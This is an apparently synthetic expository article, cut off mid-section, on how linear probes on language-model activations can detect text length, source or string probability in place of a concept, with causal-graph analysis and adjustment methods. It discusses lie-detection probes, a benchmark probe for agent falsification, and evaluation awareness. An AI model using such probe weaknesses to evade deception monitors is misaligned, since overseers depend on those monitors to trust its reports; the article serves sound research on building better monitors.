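# Confounded probes: whether a linear probe finds a concept in a model or a correlated property of the text

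## What a linear probe measures, and why text length can mislead it

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal state to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or an answer is a lie. Probes take little compute to train and run, and they are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Safety researchers hope to use them to detect lies by AI systems. But a probe can predict a property well by detecting something else that is correlated with it. If the lies in a dataset tend to be longer than the honest answers, a probe that responds to length will seem to detect lies on that dataset and will misclassify long honest answers as lies.

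### Training and testing a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, from that token and the ones before it. These vectors are called the model's activations, or hidden state. Any information the model has computed about the text by a given layer must be encoded in them, but nothing marks what each number represents. A probe looks for one property in these vectors.

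Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, followed the usual recipe. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made damaged copies by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling a run of five. The originals got the label "grammatical" and the copies "ungrammatical". (A language model that judged 5,000 of the pairs agreed about 94% of the damaged ones.) They then ran every sentence through a frozen model, one whose own weights no longer change, and kept the activation vector h at the last token. The probe gives each sentence the score

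s = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight per dimension of h and b is a constant. Logistic regression turns s into a probability and picks the w and b that make the correct labels as likely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues trained such a probe at each layer on 80% of the data, chose the layer and the penalty on the other 20%, and tested the result on separate collections of sentences with grammaticality labels.

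Mixing kinds of damage matters because insertions alone would have made the ungrammatical sentences longer on average, and length would then have been correlated with the label.

An even simpler method needs no optimisation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) classified short factual statements as true or false using the vector θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ in place of w, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the true and false statements. This difference of class means classified about as well as logistic regression.

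Probes are commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, but a probe that raises alarms needs one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that gives false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the falsifying runs. With a threshold that gives false alarms on 1%, it catches only 18.9%.

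### Three claims behind one figure

What follows from a high AUROC is less obvious than it looks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed what researchers had been concluding from successful probes and found a good deal of slack. Some spoke of the quality of the representation and others of information being readable or extractable, often without defining the terms, and a few went on to explain the model's behaviour. At least three different claims are in play:

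- The concept is *decodable*: a probe can predict its labels on held-out texts from the activations.
- The score *tracks* the concept: it moves when the concept changes, and stays put when only something else does.
- The model *uses* the concept: the information that the probe picks up plays a part in producing the model's output.

Held-out AUROC measures decodability, and even as a measure of that it needs a baseline. Belinkov lists several, including guessing the most common label and training the same probe on a network with random weights, which can do surprisingly well. Another is the control task of Hewitt and Liang, who randomised the labels to see how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Linear probes tend to pass this test, which is one reason to prefer them to more flexible classifiers. But the test can't detect a length confound. Randomising the labels breaks their link to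 length as well as to the concept, so a probe that detected only length would do well on the real labels, badly on the random ones, and pass.

AUROC does not measure whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers train the probe on saved activations and calculate its AUROC without the model's own output.

Tracking is where people most often go wrong, because it seems that a probe with perfect accuracy must be measuring the right thing. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, a comparison of equally accurate probes, gives a short counterexample. Let T be the concept and N a nuisance variable, meaning a property distinct from the concept that may explain the probe's score. (A confounder is something narrower: a nuisance variable on a back-door path, a non-causal route of association between concept and activations.) Both take the values 0 and 1. One probe outputs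 T. Another outputs T + aN, with a somewhere between 0 and 1. With lying as the concept, length as the nuisance and a = 0.5, the scores are these:

| Text | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short honest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long honest answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short lie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long lie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both columns put every lie above every honest answer, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. This holds for any a below 1, since the lies score at least 1 and the honest answers at most a. But if someone pads a short honest answer until it counts as long, T doesn't change, while T + 0.5N rises halfway to the score of a short lie. More test data of the same kind would never reveal this difference. Real length can also take more than two values, so an honest answer several times longer than anything in the test set could score above the short lies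 on T + 0.5N.

It is easy to see how length gets into a probe in the first place. Suppose, as a simplification, that activations are a sum, h = T·u + L·v + noise, where L is the length of the text, u is the direction in which the concept moves the activations and v the direction in which length does. The difference of class means is then

θ = u + ΔL·v,

where ΔL is the gap in average length between the positive and the negative texts. Any gap puts a piece of the length direction into the probe, in proportion to its size. One extra unit of length shifts the score by u·v + ΔL‖v‖². Texts of equal average length get rid of the second term only. If the model happens to store the concept and length along overlapping directions, u·v is not zero and the score still drifts with length. Logistic regression has no such tidy formula, but its training objective rewards any direction that helps to predict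 the labels, and length helps whenever the classes differ in it.

### Length inside the model

Text length can mislead a linear probe only if activations contain a linear trace of length, and they do. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write before it stopped, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets that ranged from counting exercises to competition mathematics. They compared the probes with several baselines, because an error measured in tokens is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers vary in length.

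Before Llama-3.1-8B starts answering a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, always guessing the median answer length gives an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary reduces the error to 50.5, and a linear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token reduces it to 42.3, so about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess is available from simple features of the prompt's text. Once the answer is under way, a probe that reads the activations at every token predicts the remaining length with an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for the best constant guess and 44.0 for counting down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. Probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained on shuffled targets barely improved on the constant guess. The token-by-token probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations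 of model and dataset, and beat the countdown by more than one token in 13.

These errors are fairly large, and the study excluded answers that reached a 1,024-token limit, which were about a third of the answers on one dataset. Probes trained on counting exercises also failed every time on natural-language datasets, so there may be no single "length direction" for all text. Still, these length estimates would be precise enough to distinguish two classes that differ by a few hundred tokens.

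The model may not use the estimate, even though a probe can read it. When Merzouk and colleagues pushed the activations of one layer along the probe's direction, average answer length changed from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. They did not try a random direction for comparison, and they say the result does not show that the model uses the estimate when its activations are left unchanged. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) also found that answer length can be predicted from activations. Its probe reads a small model's activations before any answer is generated and predicts how long the answers of several other models will be. On one dataset, it explained 75% of the variance in the component of length that those models shared.

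The length of the text *so far* is easier to recover than the length still to come, and it is the greater concern for a probe that reads the last token of a finished text. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, found that in Qwen2.5-7B an answer's length could be predicted from the activations at its last token as early as layer 2, but from those at its first token only from around layer 10. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, predicted how many tokens of a summary a model had written with an R² (the share of variance explained) of up to 0.99, again from the second layer. They used a small two-layer network, which can do some of the computing itself, so their figure is weaker evidence that length is *linearly* readable.

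In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A linear regression on the model's early activations recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. They found that the count lies on a curve winding through about six dimensions, so the good linear fit does not mean the model stores it along a straight line. Deleting those dimensions seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, which is separate evidence that the model uses the count.

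### Length in the datasets

The other half of the problem is that texts with and without the concept often differ in length. This usually happens unintentionally when the two sets come from different sources. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which studies whether models can tell a test from real use, began with test prompts that had a median length of 248 characters and everyday prompts with a median of 113, then matched the two sets.

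Length alone can sometimes predict with high accuracy whether a model's answer is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used only the length of a model's output and reached AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.9 would therefore be much better than length on some of these datasets but no better on others. Length can also account for signals that seem to reflect meaning. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, after controlling for output length.

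Text length can confound a probe's results. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests whether numerical representations of sentences reflect how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the number of propositions, higher than two of the three probes achieved. All three probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 after controlling for length, so they were not measuring length alone.

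Text length sometimes explains only part of a difference in activations. *Rift* (2026) compared a model's activations under instructions to lie and under honest prompts, using a measure of how many independent directions the activations fill. The lying prompts were longer, and longer prompts raise this measure. Padding the honest prompts to equal length with a repeated filler word cut the excess for lies by about a third, from 49% to 33%, but all 20 lies still scored above their honest counterparts. The test covered only 20 geographical facts, though, and the filler words introduced a new difference between the two kinds of prompt.

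### Format, source, topic, wording and string probability

Length is the easiest nuisance variable to measure, but other properties of the text usually vary with it. In the evaluation-awareness data just mentioned, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the everyday ones from logs of people chatting with an AI. Source, layout and tone therefore changed along with length, and a probe could have relied on any of them. Sometimes a confound matches the label completely. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that several lie-detection probes were trained on data where the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) is enough to predict the label, because one prompt asks for honesty and another for deception. Accuracy on such data can't show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie.

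Topic and wording can also mislead a probe, so Marks and Tegmark kept each of their datasets to one topic and one sentence template. Even so, when they took activations from a statement's last word instead of its closing punctuation, the activations sometimes varied mainly by what that word was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes transferred better between sets of sentences with more shared vocabulary and similar lengths, although they still performed well above chance after adjusting for both. Wording also makes the length probes of Merzouk and colleagues harder to interpret. Their estimate of the remaining length jumps by about 73 tokens when the model writes "Wait". This could reflect a change in the model's plans, but the same jump would occur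 if the probe had merely put a large weight on that word.

String probability, the probability that the model assigns to a text, is harder to notice than any of these and probably harder to avoid. True sentences tend to be likely sentences. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85, and in their Spanish-to-English translations at 0.95. Adding "not" changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "Paris is not in". Training a probe on plain and negated statements together therefore makes probability much less useful for predicting truth. Wang and colleagues compared their grammar probe with string probability. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with string probability, and it was better at spotting bad grammar but worse at spotting implausible meaning, which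 is roughly what one would hope for from a grammar probe. Lie detectors have done worse. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing ones on data where the true answer was the less likely one, broke a formatting instruction, or contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each detector failed at least one of these tests.

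## The causal graph of a probing study and what back-door adjustment can identify

The claim that length confounds a probe is causal, so correlations alone can't settle it. Settling it also takes assumptions about how the data came about, which a causal graph can record. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first may directly change the second. Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a simple test that uses such a graph to determine which variables a researcher must hold fixed to estimate an effect from non-randomised data.

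### A graph for labels on texts

Five variables are enough for a simple probing study:

- S, the way the researchers collected the data
- C, the concept, which is 1 or 0
- L, the length of the text
- X, the text itself
- H, the activations

If the lies come from role-play transcripts and the honest answers from a trivia site, the choice of sources affects both the concept (S → C) and the length (S → L). Concept and length both shape the text (C → X and L → X). Because the model is frozen, the text fully determines the activations (X → H). A probe's score is a function of H, so any effect on the score must come through H.

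The effect of C on H is the change in the activations that would follow if someone set C by hand. Pearl defines this intervention, now usually written do(C = c), as replacing the mechanism that normally determines C with a constant and leaving every other mechanism alone. This differs from selecting the texts that have C = 1, because those texts also have the lengths typical of their source.

In this graph, C and H are connected by two paths. C → X → H carries the effect. C ← S → L → X → H is a back-door path: it begins with an arrow into C, and it would make concept and activations correlate even if the concept had no effect on the activations at all. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables is a valid adjustment set if

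1. none of them is a descendant of C, meaning something that C affects directly or through other variables, and
2. together they block every path between C and H that begins with an arrow into C.

Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable (→ L ←). Such a path is already blocked, and holding L or one of its descendants fixed opens it.

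Length alone satisfies the criterion here. The effect is then

P(h | do(C = c)) = Σₗ P(h | c, l) · P(l).

Back-door adjustment takes the distribution of activations for the given value of the concept at each length, then averages over lengths, weighting each length by its share of the whole dataset. A naive comparison of the two classes differs only in weighting each length by P(l | c), its share within the class. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) derives an adjustment set in the same way for grammatical gender in Spanish sentences.

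The result holds only if the graph is correct. If the sources also differ in topic, there is another back-door path, C ← S → topic → X → H, and holding length fixed does not block it. Holding S itself fixed would block all such paths at once, but this requires sources that contain both lies and honest answers, and in many datasets each source supplies only one of the two.

### An example with 1,000 texts

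Suppose that length is either long (1) or short (0), and that the texts divide up like this:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 400 | 100 |
| C = 0 | 100 | 400 |

A score based only on length, 1 for long texts and 0 for short ones, classifies 800 of the 1,000 texts (80%) correctly and has an AUROC of 0.8. Its mean is 0.8 for texts with the concept and 0.2 for texts without it, a raw gap of 0.6. But texts of the same length get the same score whether or not they have the concept, so the gap is zero at each length and the adjusted gap is also zero.

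With length as the nuisance variable, the mixed score from the earlier four-row table is C + 0.5L. Its class means are 1.4 and 0.1, so the raw gap is 1.3. The class means are 1.5 and 0.5 among long texts, and 1 and 0 among short texts, so the adjusted gap is 1.

A score that depended only on the concept would also have an adjusted gap of 1. Adjustment removes the part of the raw gap that came from length, but it doesn't change how strongly the probe responds to length. Measuring that response requires estimating the effect of length with the concept held fixed, which is valid in this graph because C blocks the path L ← S → C → X → H. Long texts then score 0.5 higher than short ones in both classes. Showing that a score tracks the concept therefore requires both a large adjusted effect for the concept and an adjusted effect near zero for length.

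If we next remove the 100 short texts with the concept and the 100 long texts without it, the length score is 100% accurate on the remaining 800. The adjustment formula uses the mean score of short texts with C = 1, but there are none, so the adjusted gap is undefined. This violates positivity, the requirement that every value of the concept occurs at every value of the adjustment set. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help. C and L are now equal for every text, so C, L and any weighted average of them are the same score on this dataset.

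Statistical software may report an estimate anyway. For example, a regression that penalizes large coefficients will split the estimated effect between C and L, and the penalty alone determines the split. Nearly empty cells are also a problem. If the C = 1 class has two short texts instead of none, the gap is defined, but those two texts carry about half the weight in the adjusted mean for their class.

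The real remedy is to collect the missing texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the nuisance variable is a date. A language model has seen no data from after its training cutoff. If a benchmark combines easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about events after it, "the model answers correctly" and "the question is about the time before the cutoff" become nearly the same label, and a probe for correctness may just detect that a question mentions 2025. The study therefore added obscure pre-cutoff questions, which the model often gets wrong, and tested the probe on pre-cutoff questions only. This fills one of the two empty cells, wrong answers about events before the cutoff. The other, correct answers about events after it, presumably stays almost empty, so the result applies only to pre-cutoff questions.

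### When adjusting for length gives the wrong answer

Condition 1 of the back-door criterion is easy to overlook. Suppose lies need more words because the liar has to invent supporting detail. Then there is an arrow C → L, and length is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the concept's effect.

If the researchers had instead decided by coin toss which answers in the full table of 1,000 texts would be lies, there would be no back-door path, and the difference in length would be entirely an effect of lying. The total effect of lying on the length-only score would then be the raw gap of 0.6, not the adjusted gap of 0. Under the original graph, the total effect was 0. Both graphs fit the same 1,000 texts perfectly, so choosing between them requires knowing how the texts were produced.

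Even when length is a mediator, a large raw gap doesn't show that the score tracks the concept, because padding an honest answer could still raise its score. The part of the effect that doesn't pass through length is usually more useful for judging whether the score tracks the concept. Holding length fixed estimates that part only if nothing unmeasured affects both length and activations, and topic very plausibly does. Two arrows meet at L on the path C → L ← topic → X → H, so holding L fixed opens the path. If lies are longer and complicated topics also take more words, then among texts of equal length the lies will tend to be about simpler things, and the probe can use that difference in topic. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses the term "bad controls" for variables that can move a regression estimate away from the effect of interest when they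 are added.

Selecting data can introduce the same bias as adding a control. Suppose a dataset has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and half of each group is on topics the model knows well. The model answers everything correctly except the 250 hard questions on unfamiliar topics. Difficulty and familiarity are unrelated in the full dataset. But if a researcher keeps only the correctly answered questions, all of the remaining hard questions are on familiar topics, compared with half of the easy ones. A probe for difficulty can then score well above chance by detecting familiarity. This happens because difficulty and familiarity both affect correctness, so keeping only correct answers conditions on their common effect.

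Filters like this are common and often have a good reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model continues after a change to its written reasoning. It kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly in at least three steps, which left 7,691 of 11,390. Whether such a filter distorts a probe's result depends on what else affects correctness. The risk of distortion is probably greater where the filter removes more questions, and the model's accuracy was 86.5% on grade-school maths but only 57.9% on the hardest of the three question sets.

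### Why not adjust for the whole text?

Adjusting for the whole text X does not work, even though any of its properties might be a confounder. The text determines the concept C, so C has only one value at any given text and positivity fails completely. The text also determines the activations, so they don't vary at a given text either. X is also a descendant of C, and the back-door criterion does not allow adjusting for descendants of C.

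Social scientists met this problem earlier, when they studied how a text's properties affect its readers. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, use the example of whether a rude email gets a slower reply than a polite one. In theory, they divide the text into a part that depends only on the tone, a part that depends only on other things such as topic, and a part that depends on both. Discarding the tone-only part can restore overlap (another name for positivity) while keeping the information needed for adjustment. In practice, they train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust for those two predictions instead of the text.

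This is harder to apply to probes. A reply time is partly random, but a probe's score is an exact function of the text, so a flexible model could predict it perfectly without using the label. Gui and Veitch guard against this by giving the network a separate output for each tone. With a probe's score, though, the output for honest texts would have to extrapolate to lies.

Adjusting for a numerical summary of the text, such as an embedding, has the same problem if the summary is rich enough. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a bound on how much overlap can remain. Let e be the probability that C = 1 given the summary, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in predicting C from the summary. On texts where e lies between α and 1 − α, any such classifier errs with probability at least α, so the share of these texts can be at most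 R/α. If a classifier predicts C from the summary with 1% error, then R is at most 0.01, and no more than 10% of texts can have e between 0.1 and 0.9. An accurate probe is such a classifier, with the activations it reads as the summary, so adjusting for those activations would leave little overlap.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) adds that overlap can fail in the observed features of a text even when it holds in the process that generated the data, because many features of a text carry the same information.

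Neubrander and colleagues argue that deleting everything in the summary that predicts the concept removes too much, since confounders predict the concept by definition. In the 1,000-text example, length predicts the concept with 80% accuracy, so it would be deleted too, and the analysis could no longer adjust for it. They prefer to mask the words that define the concept ("loved" and "hated" in product reviews, say) before computing the summary. This suits concepts that come with a word list, which deception does not.

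### What it means to change a concept

The analysis so far assumes that someone could intervene on C, but for many concepts it is hard to say what that intervention would be. Grammaticality depends on a sentence's words and their order, so nobody can make an ungrammatical sentence grammatical without changing the text. A statement's truth, however, can change while its text stays the same. If Paris became part of Spain, "Paris is in France" would become false, but the frozen model's activations would not change. Only a change to the statement can affect H.

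In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call a property of a text a "latent treatment" if people can change it only by changing the text. Their main example is negativity in campaign advertisements. An advertisement that attacks an opponent may also say more about character and less about policy, so voters could be reacting to the attack or to the difference in content. Assigning advertisements to voters at random doesn't solve this, because it balances the voters but not the other properties of the advertisements. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments with text treatments. In 66% of them, another property of the text could account for the effect, and 97% used only one text per condition.

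Probing studies that compare one honest system prompt with one deceptive prompt can't separate the effect of honesty from that of other differences between the prompts. They also can't randomise readers, because the same model reads everything. Fong and Grimmer show that the effect of a measured property is identifiable if the unmeasured properties either don't affect the outcome or are independent of the measured one. The first condition is unrealistic when the outcome is a model's activations, because almost any change to a text changes them. It is more realistic when the outcome is a single probe's score, but then it amounts to assuming that the probe has no confounds.

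We can define the intervention as a procedure for writing or editing text. "Making a sentence ungrammatical" could then mean inserting a random token or deleting one, and there is no reason to expect these two interventions to change the activations equally. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that asking a language model to increase one property of its writing is likely to change related properties too, and possibly unrelated ones. An estimated "effect of deception" is therefore always the effect of a particular way of producing deceptive text.

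Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, intervene on the rules that generated the model's training data. They trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The model saw each program with its starting and final grids, but never the grids in between. They then trained probes to recover the robot's intermediate positions and directions from the activations. A probe could succeed at this even if the activations only recorded the list of commands, because it could learn to work out the robot's state from the commands.

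To test whether the probe alone had learned the states, Jin and Rinard relabelled the data as if the commands for turning and moving had swapped meanings, and kept the texts and activations the same. If it had, the swapped labels should have been as easy to learn as the true ones, because swapping the commands makes the task no harder in itself. Probes were more accurate on the true labels in every test, so the model had learned something about the states.

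However, the difference didn't rise with raw accuracy. With a one-layer network as the probe, accuracy was about 48% for steps at which training programs could end, 12 percentage points higher under the true rules than in the false world. For other steps, accuracy was about 52%, but the advantage was only 4 points.

Like the control task with random labels, this test controls for what the probe learns by itself but can't detect a length confound. It also requires an alternative world. Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and concede that such questions may have no answer. The equivalent question about deception may not have one either.

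### A graph for labels on the model's behaviour

Some probes predict what the model is about to do, such as whether its answer will be correct. The activations now come before the label, so the graph changes. Let Y be the correctness of the eventual answer and D the difficulty of the task. Difficulty affects the activations that the probe reads (D → H). It also affects correctness through other layers and later tokens that the probe doesn't read (D → Y). There may also be an arrow H → Y, but even without one, the path H ← D → Y makes the activations predict the label.

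*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An AI agent attempted each task ten times, and solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the content of each attempt and scores it by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

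Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so the pooled figure is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9. Real benchmarks have many more tasks, and λ shrinks accordingly. In the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues it was below 0.07%. If there is only one attempt per task, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no information about what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

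Comparing attempts at the same task holds difficulty fixed, and this can change the result drastically. Bulut reconstructed a published type of probe that reads a reasoning model's activations after only four tokens and predicts whether it will solve a maths problem. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. In a separate set of 192,315 answers by another model, the success rate of the *other* attempts at the same problem alone predicted an attempt's success with an AUROC of 0.873.

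Activations may still predict success within a problem. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training, the probe reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Probes fitted to single problems did much better on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92, but on two of those three the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probes may have detected length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. Across questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question.

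Positivity also limits what a probe can show before the model has written anything, because every attempt at a problem then has the same prompt and therefore the same activations. The probe can't distinguish between attempts, so its AUROC within a problem is 0.5 by construction. It may still help decide which tasks deserve more computing time. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that using a monitor to decide when to stop an attempt is worthwhile only once its within-task AUROC reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors were at 0.50 to 0.55.

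### What a probe's weights say about causes

Neuroscientists have dealt with both graphs for longer, because they also train classifiers on recordings of brain activity. They distinguish *encoding* models, which predict activity from the experimental condition, from *decoding* models, which predict the condition from the activity. A linear probe is a decoding model. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out what each kind of model can show about causes, depending on whether the condition comes before the activity (a stimulus) or after it (a response).

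In these rules, a dimension of a model's activations "varies" if it is statistically dependent on the label by itself, which an encoding model tests. It "helps" if it improves the prediction of the label when all other dimensions are already available, which a decoding model tests.

| Finding | Label comes first and is randomised | Label comes after the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Varies and helps | Effect of the label | Possibly a cause |
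| Varies, doesn't help | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Doesn't vary, helps | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| Neither | Not an effect | Not a cause |

These rules assume that influences never cancel out exactly and that there is enough data to detect every dependence. The decoding result alone supports no conclusions about causes and effects in either column.

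The third row is relevant to length. Suppose one dimension of the activations equals C + L and another equals L, where C is the concept and L is length, and the two are unrelated in the dataset. The best probe subtracts the second dimension from the first, which leaves exactly C. This probe has a large weight on a dimension that contains only length, but that weight removes length from the probe's output. Weight on a "length dimension" therefore doesn't prove that a probe is confounded.

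A decoder's weights can have the wrong sign. In a simulated experiment in *The right tool for the right question* (Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup, 2017), each unit of stimulus raises activity in one brain region by one unit. A decoder that uses all four measured regions gives this region a weight of zero. Without the visual region, the decoder gives the same region a weight of −1/7, as if the stimulus suppressed its activity. An encoding model recovers the true effect in both cases because it models each region separately.

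Encoding models have this advantage only when the stimulus is randomised. The concept in a typical probing dataset isn't randomised, so regressing the activations on C alone also picks up the back-door path through length. Including length in that regression is one way to adjust for it, if the regression has the right functional form. Residualization, another common attempt at adjustment, regresses each activation dimension on length and keeps only the residuals.

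The question of whether the model *uses* a concept belongs in the right-hand column, because the model's output comes after its activations. There, the rules can exclude causes but can't establish one. A valid back-door adjustment for length doesn't change this, because it estimates the concept's effect on the activations, and later layers may not use the direction in which the concept moves those activations.

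## Studies that adjust for length statistically

Some early probing work controlled for text length. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's parse tree, the number of nested levels of phrases. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe could do well by estimating length. To prevent this, they sampled sentences so that depth and length were uncorrelated. For example, their data include a 22-token sentence with a depth of only 5, the smallest of the eight depths in the task.

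After the sampling, a classifier given only sentence length predicted the depth correctly 18.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth. (Eight equally common depths would give 12.5%, so the classes must have differed in size.) The sampling had made length almost useless for predicting depth, but a classifier that used only the words in each sentence still reached 24.1%. Length remained informative in some other tasks. It predicted the tense of the main verb with 56.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

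### Length baselines and matched data

A length-only classifier is the easiest check to run. If a probe's AUROC is higher than any function of length can reach, the probe must be using something besides length, though it may be using length too. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, 400 of the 500 texts with the concept are long and 400 of the 500 without it are short, so length alone has an AUROC of 0.8. The scores C and C + 0.5L both have an AUROC of 1 and beat this baseline by the same margin, even though only the second uses length. Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's therefore doesn't give the share of the result that is due to the concept.

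Stratifying by length means comparing only texts of equal length. Bulut's formula, which splits a pooled AUROC into comparisons within and between problems, can also split it into comparisons within and between lengths. In the example, 32% of the pairs of a positive and a negative text have the same length. The length score has an AUROC of 0.5 on those pairs and 0.94 on the rest, and 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 gives the pooled 0.8. Reporting the AUROC for same-length pairs separately would expose a probe that detected only length, because it would score 0.5 on them.

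Matching gives the same comparison by discarding texts. Keeping 100 texts from each of the four cells leaves 400 in which length doesn't predict the concept. A matched test set still won't show that a probe scoring texts as C + 0.5L relies partly on length, because that score ranks every text with the concept above every text without it. Matching the training set helps more, because it removes the gap in average length that shifts a difference-of-means probe towards the length direction. Matching leaves few texts when few in the two classes have similar lengths, and is impossible when none do.

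### Why shuffled labels don't reveal a length confound

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed the random-label control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure memorisation by the probe, not confounding. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but also reached 92.8% on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about the activations.

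These control tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, where the simplest version is to give each text a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, says that high selectivity shows that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The length-only probe is a counterexample, because its selectivity on the 1,000 texts would be about 30 points (80% accuracy with the real labels minus 50% with random ones).

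Permutation tests also can't show whether a probe found the concept or a confounder such as length. They shuffle the labels many times, retrain the probe on each shuffled set, and count how often it does at least as well as it did on the real labels. A small p-value means that the labels and the activations are associated, but a confounder can produce that association. With 1,000 texts, accuracy on shuffled labels would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a length-only probe with 80% accuracy would easily pass the test. Pradhan and Goley (2026) report a case with real data in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They trained a classifier only on text length, and none of 1,000 label shuffles matched its AUROC of 0.812.

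Researchers can control for a nuisance variable by shuffling labels only among texts that share the same value of that variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation vector from that reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch it into another run. Vectors from later in the reasoning succeed less often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. Shuffling the labels separately at each position keeps the link between label and position but breaks any other link between label and activations. A probe that detected only position would therefore do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 of the study's probes did better on the real labels, with an average advantage in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.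 The same control would work for length if researchers grouped texts into narrow length bands.

### Taking length out of the activations

Residualization keeps all the texts and changes the activations instead. Let hⱼ be one dimension of the activations and L the length of the text. The residual is

rⱼ = hⱼ − (αⱼ + βⱼL), with βⱼ = cov(hⱼ, L) / var(L).

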